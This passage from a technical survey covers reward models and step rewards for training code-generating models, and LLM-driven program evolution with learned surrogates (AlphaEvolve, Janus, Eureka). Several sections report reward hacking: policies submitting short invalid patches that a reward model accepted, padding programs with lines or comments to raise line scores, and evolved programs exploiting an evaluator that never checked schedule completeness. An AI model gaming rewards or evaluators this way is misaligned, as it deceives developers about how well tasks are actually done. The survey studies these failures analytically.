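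A reward model that measures only task difficulty can have good calibration and a high AUC but teach the policy nothing. Suppose the policy solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the reward model gives every attempt its task's success rate as a score. The model's calibration error is 0 and its pooled AUC is 0.90, both better than SWE-RM's. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, so every advantage is zero.

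In an appendix, Shum and colleagues give a theoretical argument for AUC and calibration. They compare the training update from the score $s$ with the ideal one from the true label $c$, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is the change to the policy that makes attempt $\tau$ more probable. Shum and colleagues argue in the appendix that a fraction $1 - \mathrm{AUC}$ of correct-wrong pairs pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average update as the true label. These formulas leave out the group average that GRPO and GSPO subtract. Shum and colleagues write that the analysis extends simply to GRPO, but subtracting that average removes differences between tasks.

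The calibration claim fails even without a group average. The model that scores every attempt with its task's success rate $p_q$ is perfectly calibrated, yet its average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_q\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big] = p_q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big] = 0$$

because a policy can't make all its attempts more probable at once. The true label would generally give a nonzero update. Calibration would guarantee the right update only if attempts with the same score didn't differ systematically in whether they were correct.

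The appendix also states that miscalibration always makes updates noisier, but halving every score of a calibrated model miscalibrates it and cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter.

AUC and calibration can still be useful warning signs, because a reward model that confuses correct and wrong attempts across tasks often confuses them within tasks too. When Shum and colleagues plotted scores for eight randomly chosen tasks, the Claude-data model gave low scores to many correct attempts and high scores to many wrong ones. This is consistent with poor ranking within tasks, but eight tasks is a small sample.

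Both measures matter when scores are compared across tasks. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) used a reward model to pick the best 4,000 of 16,000 attempts across all tasks, and trained a policy to imitate them. That policy solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for a policy trained on 4,000 random attempts. If models A and B each had to pick the best two of their six programs this way, A would choose both correct ones, but B would choose an incorrect one.

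### Measuring the order within each task

Within a task, selection results measure only which attempt the reward model ranks first. Suppose a reward model gives eight programs scores from 0.8 down to 0.1 in equal steps. The four correct programs get 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four wrong ones get the scores in between. Selection picks a correct program. In training, though, the correct programs have an average advantage of −0.44 and the wrong ones +0.44, and three of the four correct programs become less probable. The AUC within this group is only 0.25, which would have revealed the problem.

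In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Shum and colleagues' evaluation data would allow the same calculation, since it contains 32 attempts per task, though tasks where all attempts succeed or all fail would have to be excluded. Comparing the Claude-data and mixed-data models on this measure would test whether ranking within tasks explains the collapse. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, likewise concludes that GRPO depends on the order within a group and that wrongly ordered pairs misdirect training.

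Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that orders every pair correctly, if the scores for the policy's likely outputs are too close together. The time to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores for one prompt, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. They analyse training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does, which should weaken the effect.

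For rewards that only accept or reject, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple condition. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In an idealized version of GRPO, the policy's share of wrong answers, $p$, changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear over time, and if it is negative, they take over. A reward model can have a positive $J$ over all tasks together and a negative one on some of them, which is another reason to measure within tasks. The condition also assumes that $J$ stays the same, while a policy that finds a weakness in its reward model lowers $J$ as it trains.

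A reward model can have high accuracy even when its $J$ is zero. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of a repair attempt and then judge whether the attempt is correct, using test results as labels. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's published counts for 43,445 attempts.

| Stage | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | $J$ |
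|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 85% | 0.00 |
| After imitating annotated examples | 66% | 67% | 38% | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 36% | 0.49 |

The untrained model accepted successes and failures equally often, so its judgements did not help distinguish them. After the first stage, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as a model that accepted everything. Hu and Chong leave using their model as a training reward to future work.

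### Earlier reward models and later tests

SWE-RM had several predecessors, which their developers call verifiers. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on 2,636 attempts and R2E-Gym's on 3,321, and both accept up to 32,000 tokens. DeepSWE's verifier is an improved version of R2E-Gym's and accepts up to 76,000. Shum and colleagues compared two of the three with SWE-RM on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of the tasks without selection among its attempts.

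| Reward model | Pooled AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym verifier has nearly the same pooled AUC as SWE-RM but is useless for selection. This is partly because most attempts don't fit in its short context. Context length is a weaker explanation for DeepSWE's verifier, which can fit most attempts but still gains only 1.6 points. This is what you would expect if pooled AUC mainly reflected how well a model identifies easy tasks, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

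AUCs from different papers aren't comparable either. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures from several models, Zeng and colleagues measured 0.610 for SWE-Gym's verifier, 0.643 for R2E-Gym's and 0.667 for DeepSWE's. Their own reward model, Dockerless, reached 0.810. It searches the project's code for evidence before evaluating a patch and, unlike the others, is also given a correct patch.

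Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between the mixed-data and Claude-data models, but two experiments from 2026 are similar. Zeng and colleagues trained the same policy with GRPO on three rewards. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
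| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The reward model with the higher AUC trained the better policy, as Shum and colleagues would predict. But Zeng and colleagues report no collapse with the DeepSWE verifier, which only failed to help. Their runs lasted 50 steps, which may have been too short for a collapse to occur.

*SWE-World* (2026) does report a collapse. Its reward model is given the tests and a correct patch, predicts the test results without running anything, and returns 0 or 1. A version that writes out its reasoning before answering was right 71.2% of the time and trained a policy steadily. A version without this reasoning was right only 57.8% of the time, and after about 20 steps of training with it, the policy's attempts became very short. *SWE-World* attributes this to reward hacking, saying the policy had learned to submit short, invalid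 patches that the reward model accepted. Because this reward is 0 or 1 rather than a graded probability, false passes explain the collapse better than poor calibration does. Shum and colleagues don't describe what their policy produced when it collapsed, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there.

### What faulty tests do to these results

Most of these figures depend on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of its 500 tasks. When unfair tests reject a correct repair, a reward model that rightly gives the repair a high score is marked wrong, and its measured AUC and calibration get worse. The published values may therefore understate how well these models judge repairs. They could also overstate it, because a model trained on results from similar tests may have learned to predict what usually passes them rather than what fixes the reported bug.

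Flawed tests are less of a problem for comparing training rewards, since every policy faces the same tests. If no policy could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, removing them would widen the combined reward's lead from 3.0 to about 3.6 points. But policies can pass unfair tests by luck or from memory, and the lead is only 15 tasks, so results on the 82 flawed tasks could explain part of it. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the combined reward also leads on the other four benchmarks.

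## Rewards for unfinished programs and single steps

A finished program gets one score for many decisions, and working out which decisions led to that score is called the credit assignment problem. If a ten-line insertion sort contains one reversed comparison, the binary reward for the whole program is 0, and GRPO typically gives all ten lines the same negative advantage, including the nine correct ones. Training can still work, because the correct lines also appear in programs that pass, while the reversed comparison rarely does. But separating correct lines from errors this way takes many programs, and it is impossible if none of them pass. The problem is less severe in control tasks that give a reward at every time step.

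### The value of a partial program

The value of a partial program $s$ is the probability that a particular policy $\pi$ will complete it correctly:

$$V^\pi(s) = P(\text{the finished program passes} \mid s, \pi)$$

Value and correctness can differ for the same line. The first line of a merge sort may be correct but still lower the value if the policy usually makes mistakes when writing the merge step and rarely makes them when writing an insertion sort. A line that sorts a list in the wrong order is incorrect, but the value stays high if the policy usually reverses the list afterwards.

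Value measures how often the policy reaches a correct completion, which is also different from whether one exists. In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so you can complete almost any partial program correctly by starting again underneath it. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about policies that revise a program over several turns. It rewards each turn separately because a policy can recover the correct code from any earlier attempt in a single turn. But policies often fail to make this recovery, which lowers the value of the earlier attempt.

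### Running partial programs

In *Write, Execute, Assess*, Ellis, Nye and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the value of programs that add and subtract circles and rectangles to reproduce a target image. After each line, an interpreter draws everything built so far. The network receives these drawings and the target instead of the program's text, so it doesn't have to learn how a small change in the text changes the drawing.

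During training, the policy writes a complete program, which gets a binary reward $R$. Every intermediate state $s_t$ gets the same label, and the value network $v$ learns by maximizing

$$R\sum_t \log v(s_t) + (1-R)\sum_t \log\big(1-v(s_t)\big)$$

If a state leads to success three times out of ten, this sum is largest at $v = 0.3$. The average over many programs shows which line was at fault, even though a single program's label doesn't.

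The search keeps a population of partial programs. It extends each with a line from the policy, then resamples the population in proportion to value. If three partial programs have values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a new population of ten contains on average six copies of the first, three of the second and one of the third.

The full system reproduced some 3D shapes with programs of up to 19 lines, while versions missing one of its parts succeeded only with programs of up to 3 lines. For 2D images, the longest successful programs were 22 lines for the full system and 19 for the reduced versions. These maximums are weak evidence of typical performance. On 87 text-editing problems, the value-guided search solved the most problems and examined about a tenth as many partial programs as earlier approaches.

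This works because an unfinished drawing program still produces a partial drawing. For text editing, Ellis and colleagues had to change the language so that unfinished programs produced meaningful output. Other programs, such as merge sort, return nothing useful when they are only half written.

### Completing a program many times

For ordinary code, the policy can complete the same partial program several times, and the share of completions that pass the tests estimates its value. Suppose 6 of 8 completions pass before a line is added and 2 of 8 pass afterwards. The line's estimated contribution is

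$$\frac{2}{8} - \frac{6}{8} = -0.5$$

The standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.22$$

A rough 95% interval is −0.92 to −0.08, so the line probably does harm, but the harm could be slight or nearly total. If the line made no difference and every completion had a 50% chance of passing, a gap of four or more would still appear about 8% of the time. A 20-line program in which no line mattered would have one or two such gaps on average.

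Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 150 completions for each partial program, or 3,000 for a program of 20 lines. Even then, the estimate applies only to the policy that generated the completions, and it reflects any errors in the tests.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, reduced the computation needed by using a coarser label. They labeled a partial program correct if any of 20 completions passed every test, then used binary search to find the first line after which none passed. A 20-line program needs at most five checks, or 100 completions.

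This label misses most of what a line contributes. At a success rate of 25%, at least one of 20 completions passes 99.7% of the time, so the line in the example, which cuts the rate from 75% to 25%, would almost certainly count as correct. At a rate of 2%, the label is "correct" only a third of the time. When a line is mistakenly labeled "incorrect", every later line gets that label too.

The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps towards a result. They tried using it in two ways during PPO training. In the first, they added its line scores to the binary reward. In the second, they left the reward unchanged and used the model as the starting point for PPO's value network. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

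| Use of the process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 51.7 |
| Line rewards | 56.0 | 53.7 |
| Starting point for the value network | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 56.6 | 54.8 |

Initializing the value network from the reward model helped as much as using that model to reward individual lines of code, so much of the benefit was available without changing the reward.

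The gains also depended on which labelled programs Dai and colleagues used to train the process reward model. When they used all of them, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2 it reached without a process reward model. Two other selections gave 27.8 and 26.9. Training only on failed programs that began with a correct part gave 29.8, the only score above the baseline. The researchers compared the selections on a benchmark they also used for their main results, so the reported gain on it may be somewhat too high. For responses under 100 tokens, the process reward model made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

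The policy could also exploit the line scores. Each line with a positive score added to the total, so writing more lines raised the reward. The researchers divided the scores by the number of lines to prevent this. Comments could also earn positive scores and are easier to write than correct code, so the researchers labelled them 0.

### Editing one line and re-running the tests

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, labelled lines without sampling completions. Their system, PRLCoder, starts from a correct solution:

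1. Every line of the original solution gets a positive label.
2. A language model rewrites one line, either to change what it does or to keep its function.
3. The tests run on the rewritten line together with the rest of the original program.
4. The new line gets a positive label if every test passes and a negative one otherwise.
5. The reward model sees the program only up to that line and learns to predict the label.

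Each label takes one run of the tests instead of 20 completions, but the label measures whether a line fits the original remaining lines. If the rewrite changes `total = 0` to `count = 0`, the later lines fail because they still use `total`. The label is then negative, even though a policy completing the program could use the new name.

Here too, the tests were too weak to catch every error. The problems came from MBPP, which has three tests for each, and some faulty rewrites passed all three, so the researchers had a language model write more tests.

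The reward model recognized 84% of the positive examples and 65% of the negative ones. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one line in 83% of correct ten-line programs. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a 770-million-parameter policy solved with one, ten and 80 programs.

| Training reward | 1 program | 10 programs | 80 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
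| PPOCoder | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Whole-program reward model | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that process supervision works better than scoring outcomes. Their results support this with ten and 80 programs, but with one program, the whole-program reward model did best, though it was trained on the same edited code. The test set has only 100 problems, so PRLCoder's lead over PPOCoder with 80 programs is about two problems. PRLCoder's gain over the untrained policy was larger on problems with long solutions, where the result with 80 programs rose from 50.0 to 59.6. Dai and colleagues also found more benefit for longer responses.

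### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards for single steps can change which policy is best, as the exploits with additional lines and comments show. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of step reward that can't. You choose a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When an action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent gets an additional reward of

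$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a common choice for code, the additional rewards for a program written in $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the terms in between cancel. If every finished program has a potential of 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every program written for that problem. The expected reward of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Comments and padding add nothing to the sum, because any potential gained along the way is subtracted by the time the program is finished.

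The value of a partial program is a natural choice of potential. Suppose the value starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one line and falls to 0.25 after the next, and a third line finishes the program, where the potential is set to 0. The additional rewards are +0.25, −0.5 and −0.25. If the program also receives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, its total reward is +0.5 if it passes and −0.5 if it fails. The difference is still 1, but the second line now receives a penalty of 0.5 for lowering the value.

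The guarantee has three conditions for code:

- The potential depends only on the problem and the text so far.
- The step reward is the difference between two potentials, with the same $\gamma$ that the learner uses.
- All finished programs have the same potential.

The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, so a poor potential can still slow learning. If GRPO sums a program's rewards into one score, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every program in the group, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping can help only when the learner gives different steps different credit, as PPO does.

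None of the line rewards here meets the conditions. Dai and colleagues add the line scores rather than the differences between them. They also divide by the program's final length and weight the scores by 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes, so a line's reward depends on what happens later. If line scores stay between −1 and 1, a failing program gets at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so no failing program outranks a passing one. But training could still favour a policy that never passes over one that sometimes does. If all its lines score 1, the policy that never passes gets 0.25, while a policy that passes 20% of the time and whose failures score 0 gets at most 0.205 on average.

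PRLCoder's reward adds up the line scores and leaves out the test results. Ten lines that score 0.5 each would get a higher reward (5) than four lines that score 0.9 each (3.6). *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a method tested mainly on web pages written in React, spreads penalties from a compiler, a style checker and a language-model judge over nearby lines. Penalties remove the incentive to add lines just to raise the reward, but like PRLCoder's line scores, they don't cancel out over the whole program.

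Dai and colleagues' reward could meet the conditions with a small adjustment. It would reward the change in the model's score from one line to the next, with a fixed weight, and the score of every finished program would be set to 0. Initializing the value network from the process reward model doesn't raise this problem, because it leaves the reward unchanged.

### Scoring the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before the code, and a reward model can score that reasoning. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of each reasoning step as the average pass ratio of the programs that follow from it. In the paper's illustration, the six programs that follow from one step average 0.57, but the three that also share a later step average 0.21, so the later step looks like a mistake.

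Their reward model reads the reasoning together with the finished code and its test results, so it can identify faulty steps only after the program has run and can't score an unfinished program. A process reward model trained the usual way, without the code and test results, was no better than random scores at choosing among candidates. That model was also trained on correct-or-incorrect labels instead of pass ratios, so the missing code and test results may not explain the whole difference. But general-purpose language models also judged reasoning steps better when they were given the code and its results.

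CodePRM finds weak steps in a program that failed its public tests and has a language model rewrite them. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved one to eight more problems per hundred than RethinkMCTS, the strongest alternative, on each of six problem sets. It also led on all six with a second model. The researchers didn't use CodePRM's scores as a training reward.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code generation needs a trained process reward model. In its experiments, feedback on finished programs worked better than feedback on single lines, which is based on limited information about an incomplete idea.

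Posterior-GRPO uses a reasoning score in training. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its current version, under a new name, in *ReCode*. They had a language model improve some pieces of reasoning and insert subtle errors into others, then trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model gives the whole reasoning text a single score between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show which step was at fault, despite the name "process reward".

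The reasoning score worked best with the gate, which requires the program to pass every test. When the researchers added the score to the other rewards without the gate, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the pass ratio also did worse than the gate. With the gate, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5 over nine benchmark scores, compared with 54.9 for GRPO without the reasoning score and 50.4 before training.

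The gated reward isn't potential-based either. Apart from a point for correct formatting, a policy that passes 80% of the time with reasoning scores of 0.3 averages $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$, while one that passes 60% of the time with scores of 0.9 averages $0.6 \times 1.9 = 1.14$. The gate stops a wrong program from outranking a correct one, but training could still produce a policy that is correct less often.

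Breaking ties between correct programs might explain some of the improvement, but probably not all. When Fan and colleagues replaced their reward model with Skywork's general one, performance on LiveCodeBench was worse over the first 500 steps. The two models had almost the same accuracy (62.6% and 61.6%) on 219 pairs of good and bad reasoning, so this is another case where a selection test failed to predict how well a reward model trains a policy.

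### Rewarding predictions about execution

If the task is to predict what a program does, an interpreter can check single steps exactly. In the first stage of ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues run short Python programs, record each executed statement along with the variables' values and types, and turn the record into questions. For a loop that starts with $x = 3$ and doubles $x$ while it is below 10, they could ask for the value of $x$ after the second pass (12) or for the next statement to run.

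The reward combines the predicted output with the answers about the steps:

$$R = 2\big((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the model predicts the program's output correctly and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of up to ten questions that it answers correctly. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A model that gets the output and seven of ten questions right receives 1.7, while one that guesses the output correctly but gets only two questions right receives 1.2.

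The interpreter supplies the answers, so there is no learned judge to exploit. But the steps come from programs the model didn't write, so the reward doesn't show which parts of the model's own programs made them pass or fail. It trains a skill that may help the model write code later. In the second stage, the pass ratio is the only reward for writing programs, so the step rewards can't change what counts as a good program.

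Training that included questions about steps raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven measures of predicting execution from 60.8 to 80.8. A version with the same preliminary training but no such questions reached 76.3. About 92% of the difference between the two versions comes from predicting variable states and the order of statements, which the questions train directly. The questions added only 0.9 to 2.1 points on the three measures of predicting a program's output, and the score for predicting inputs from outputs fell by 3.3 points.

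After the second stage, the model averaged 57.1 on nine code-writing scores, compared with 54.9 without the questions about steps. Seven of the nine scores were higher, including all three levels of LiveCodeBench, and the other two were lower by at most 0.6 points. This is the best evidence here that rewards for single steps can improve finished programs even when they aren't part of the reward for writing those programs.

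## Learned scores when running a program is expensive

An evaluator can check a sorting routine in a fraction of a second, and the search ends once the routine passes every test. A program that charges a battery quickly without wearing it out is harder to score. Its score is the number of charging cycles the battery survives, and nobody knows the highest possible score. *Janus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that testing one charging scheme on a physical cell takes about four days.

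### Program evolution with a language model

Two systems from Google DeepMind made this kind of search well known. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, a language model repeatedly rewrites one function inside an otherwise fixed program. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues published in 2025, can edit much larger programs. Both repeat the same loop:

1. A database stores a starting program and its score.
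2. The system picks a few stored programs and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new program or an edit to an old one.
4. The evaluator runs the result and returns a score.
5. The database stores the program with its score, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

*FrugalEvo* (2026) writes one round of the loop as

$$x_{t+1} \sim G(\,\cdot \mid C(\mathcal{D}_t))$$

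where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the database after $t$ rounds, $C$ chooses what goes into the prompt, and $G$ is the language model. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so the score is a fitness function and not a training reward. It affects later programs only through what the model reads.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied at two levels. An evaluator can verify the new procedure exactly in less than a millisecond, but that doesn't show whether 47 is possible. NetSyn could stop as soon as a program reproduced its examples, but someone has to decide how long to keep funding a search like AlphaEvolve's.

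Such a score also has no natural zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, used roulette-wheel selection among the top fifth of the population, which makes a parent that scores 2 twice as likely to be drawn as one that scores 1. If you add 10 to every score, the first parent is only 9% more likely to be drawn than the second, although the programs are the same.

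When the maximum score is unknown, a program that exploits the evaluator can also look like a record. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies on a task of scheduling database transactions in workloads of 100. The score was $10^6/(1+m)$, where $m$ was the total running time. One strategy's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. It scheduled only one transaction from each workload, which the evaluator accepted because it never checked that the schedule was complete. Another strategy's best program scored 4,973 by leaving out about 45 transactions in one workload. The third strategy's best program scheduled every transaction and scored lowest, at 4,386.

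### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

When each real evaluation takes hours, a search can use a surrogate, a fast stand-in that predicts the score. The simplest approach is to keep the candidate with the highest predicted score, but this favours candidates whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

Suppose the true scores $y$ of 100 candidates follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate predicts $s = y + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $y$ and has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the expected true score of a candidate with prediction $s$ is

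$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the highest of the 100 predictions averages about 3.5, but that candidate's true score averages only 1.8. About half of its predicted score is therefore error, even though the surrogate does not overrate programs on average.

Using the predictions only as a filter works much better. If the search runs the real evaluator on the ten candidates with the highest predicted scores and keeps the best, the expected true score is about 2.4. Evaluating all 100 would raise that to 2.5 but require ten times as many evaluator runs.

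The problem is worse when some candidates are unlike those the surrogate learned from. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 for 100 familiar candidates and 2 for 100 unfamiliar ones, with the same spread of true scores in both groups. The highest prediction is about 2.6 among the familiar candidates and 5.6 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search nearly always picks an unfamiliar one. Its true score averages 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the familiar candidate with the highest prediction. Each round of such a search moves further into the region where the surrogate is least reliable.

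Liu and colleagues showed this with a protein that glows green, using other researchers' brightness measurements for many variants. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein and used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved away from the natural protein, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

A noisy evaluator causes the same bias without any surrogate. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined searches for programs that combine several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. Each search measured a program's accuracy only three times. When the researchers measured the selected programs ten times on the same validation problems, the measured accuracy fell for every search method. On new problems, the programs from all the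 searches initially did worse than a hand-written program that takes a majority vote among the model's answers.

### Surrogates that a language model writes

A surrogate usually belongs to a fixed family of models, such as neural networks, and learns everything about the task from past evaluations. With only a few dozen evaluations, it may miss an abrupt change, such as the point at which a computer network becomes congested. In Janus, a language model writes the surrogate as a program, so knowledge of the field can guide the choice of equations and conditions.

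A small experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this idea. They used several surrogates to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts dropping packets. All the surrogates learned from the same 12 simulations. On eight new network settings, the predictions of the surrogate that the language model wrote were off by an average of 0.5 positions in the list of tested sender counts, compared with 2.1 for the best conventional surrogate.

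Each surrogate in Janus has two parts:

$$e = (g, \theta(\mathcal{A}))$$

The language model writes the structure $g$, and Janus fits the adjustable numbers $\theta$ to the archive $\mathcal{A}$ of real outcomes. For example, a surrogate for battery charging could contain a formula for wear at high temperatures, with the size of the effect as one of the adjustable numbers. When new outcomes arrive, Janus can refit that number without having the language model write new code.

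Two populations evolve together, one of surrogates and one of target programs, which are the programs that solve the task:

1. The language model reads some existing surrogates and a record of their ranking errors, and writes a new one. Janus fits it to the archive and tests how well it ranks the programs there.
2. The language model writes new target programs, starting from programs that have passed a real evaluation. Several surrogates score each one, and Janus puts it in a queue.
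3. At regular intervals, Janus runs the real evaluator on a program from the queue. A valid program enters the population with its real score, and Janus discards the prediction.
4. After each batch of real outcomes, Janus refits the surrogates and rescores the queue.

The test in step 1 decides whether a surrogate survives. Its score is

$$F(e) = \lambda_R\,(1-R_k) + \lambda_N\,N_k + \lambda_\rho\,\rho$$

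$R_k$ is the normalized gap between the best program in the archive and the best one in the surrogate's top $k$. $N_k$ measures how well the predicted top $k$ matches the true one, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the whole archive. The weights $\lambda$ are larger for the first two terms. A surrogate that orders the worst 90 of 100 programs correctly and the best ten in reverse has a rank correlation of 0.998, but the program it ranks first is only the tenth best.

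A surrogate can be reliable for some kinds of target program but not others, so Janus groups programs by code similarity and keeps a separate record for each surrogate in each group. After $n$ real evaluations in a group, the surrogate's record there has weight $n/(n+\kappa)$ in its credit, and $F(e)$ has the remaining weight. A recommendation that is invalid or brings no improvement lowers that credit.

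Janus ranks the programs in its queue by predicted score plus two bonuses, one for programs on which the surrogates are uncertain or disagree, and one for programs unlike those it already has. If the search accepted predicted scores as final, the uncertainty bonus would make the selection bias worse. In Janus, a misplaced bonus wastes at most one real evaluation, and the result corrects the surrogates where they are weakest. Janus also sends some programs to the real evaluator without ranking them, in case all the surrogates score a good program too low.

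### Janus against the same search without surrogates

The main baseline, in the style of AlphaEvolve, evolves only target programs. It starts from the same program and uses the same number of real evaluations. Liu and colleagues ran each method three times on five tasks. The last two columns show how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Real evaluation | Janus | Baseline |
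|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a battery quickly | 30 simulated cycles at each of three temperatures | 32 | 82 |
| Manage a network queue | Six simulations of 8 seconds of traffic | 100 | 222 |
| Send two colours of light to different outputs | Light simulation on a 480 × 320 grid | 40 | 48 |
| Control a chemical reactor | One-hour batch under three conditions | 3 | 15 |
| Restock shops with perishable goods | 36 simulated periods of 180 days | 5 | 29 |

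Janus needed 59.1% fewer evaluations than the baseline on average, with reductions ranging from 17% to 83%. The two largest reductions were on tasks that the baseline solved within 30 evaluations, where a surrogate is least necessary. Janus also finished with a better program than the baseline on all five tasks. It outperformed the strongest human-designed method on every task, while the baseline fell short of that method on two.

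A bad surrogate can be worse than none. One alternative used a standard statistical model to predict scores from the similarity of the programs' code. It did worse than the baseline on four of the five tasks, probably because programs with similar code can behave very differently.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether evolving the surrogates improved them. They compared the first surrogate with the best later one on the same 40 programs, which they hadn't used for fitting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top three, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for batteries, from 0 to 0.69 for the network queue and from 0.61 to 0.92 for light. When the surrogates couldn't evolve, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network task, which allowed 200 real evaluations, and by 34% on the light task, which allowed 70.

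Some of Janus's advantage comes from writing more programs. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation as the baseline, so it could choose among several drafts. The extra tokens are worthwhile when an evaluation takes days, but less clearly so on these benchmarks, whose simulations are much smaller than the ones that motivate the method. A realistic network test, for instance, involves 6,144 computers and takes 11 to 27 hours.

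Janus's advantage also depends on the language model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Janus led the baseline on the battery task throughout the budget. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus had a lower average over the budget than the baseline (106.7% against 119.6%) but still finished ahead.

The "real" evaluator for batteries also relies on a prediction, because it simulates 30 cycles and then uses a separate model to estimate how many cycles the battery would last. If this model overrated a charging scheme, the scheme would pass every check in Janus, and only a test on a physical battery would reveal the error.

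### When the program is a reward function

When a language model writes reward functions as code, the reward design problem becomes program evolution, with a full training run for each evaluation.

Eureka established this approach in 2023. In each round, GPT-4 writes a batch of reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and measures its success at the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and statistics on how each of its terms changed during training, and writes an improved batch. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 reward functions each, so one search took 80 training runs. Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

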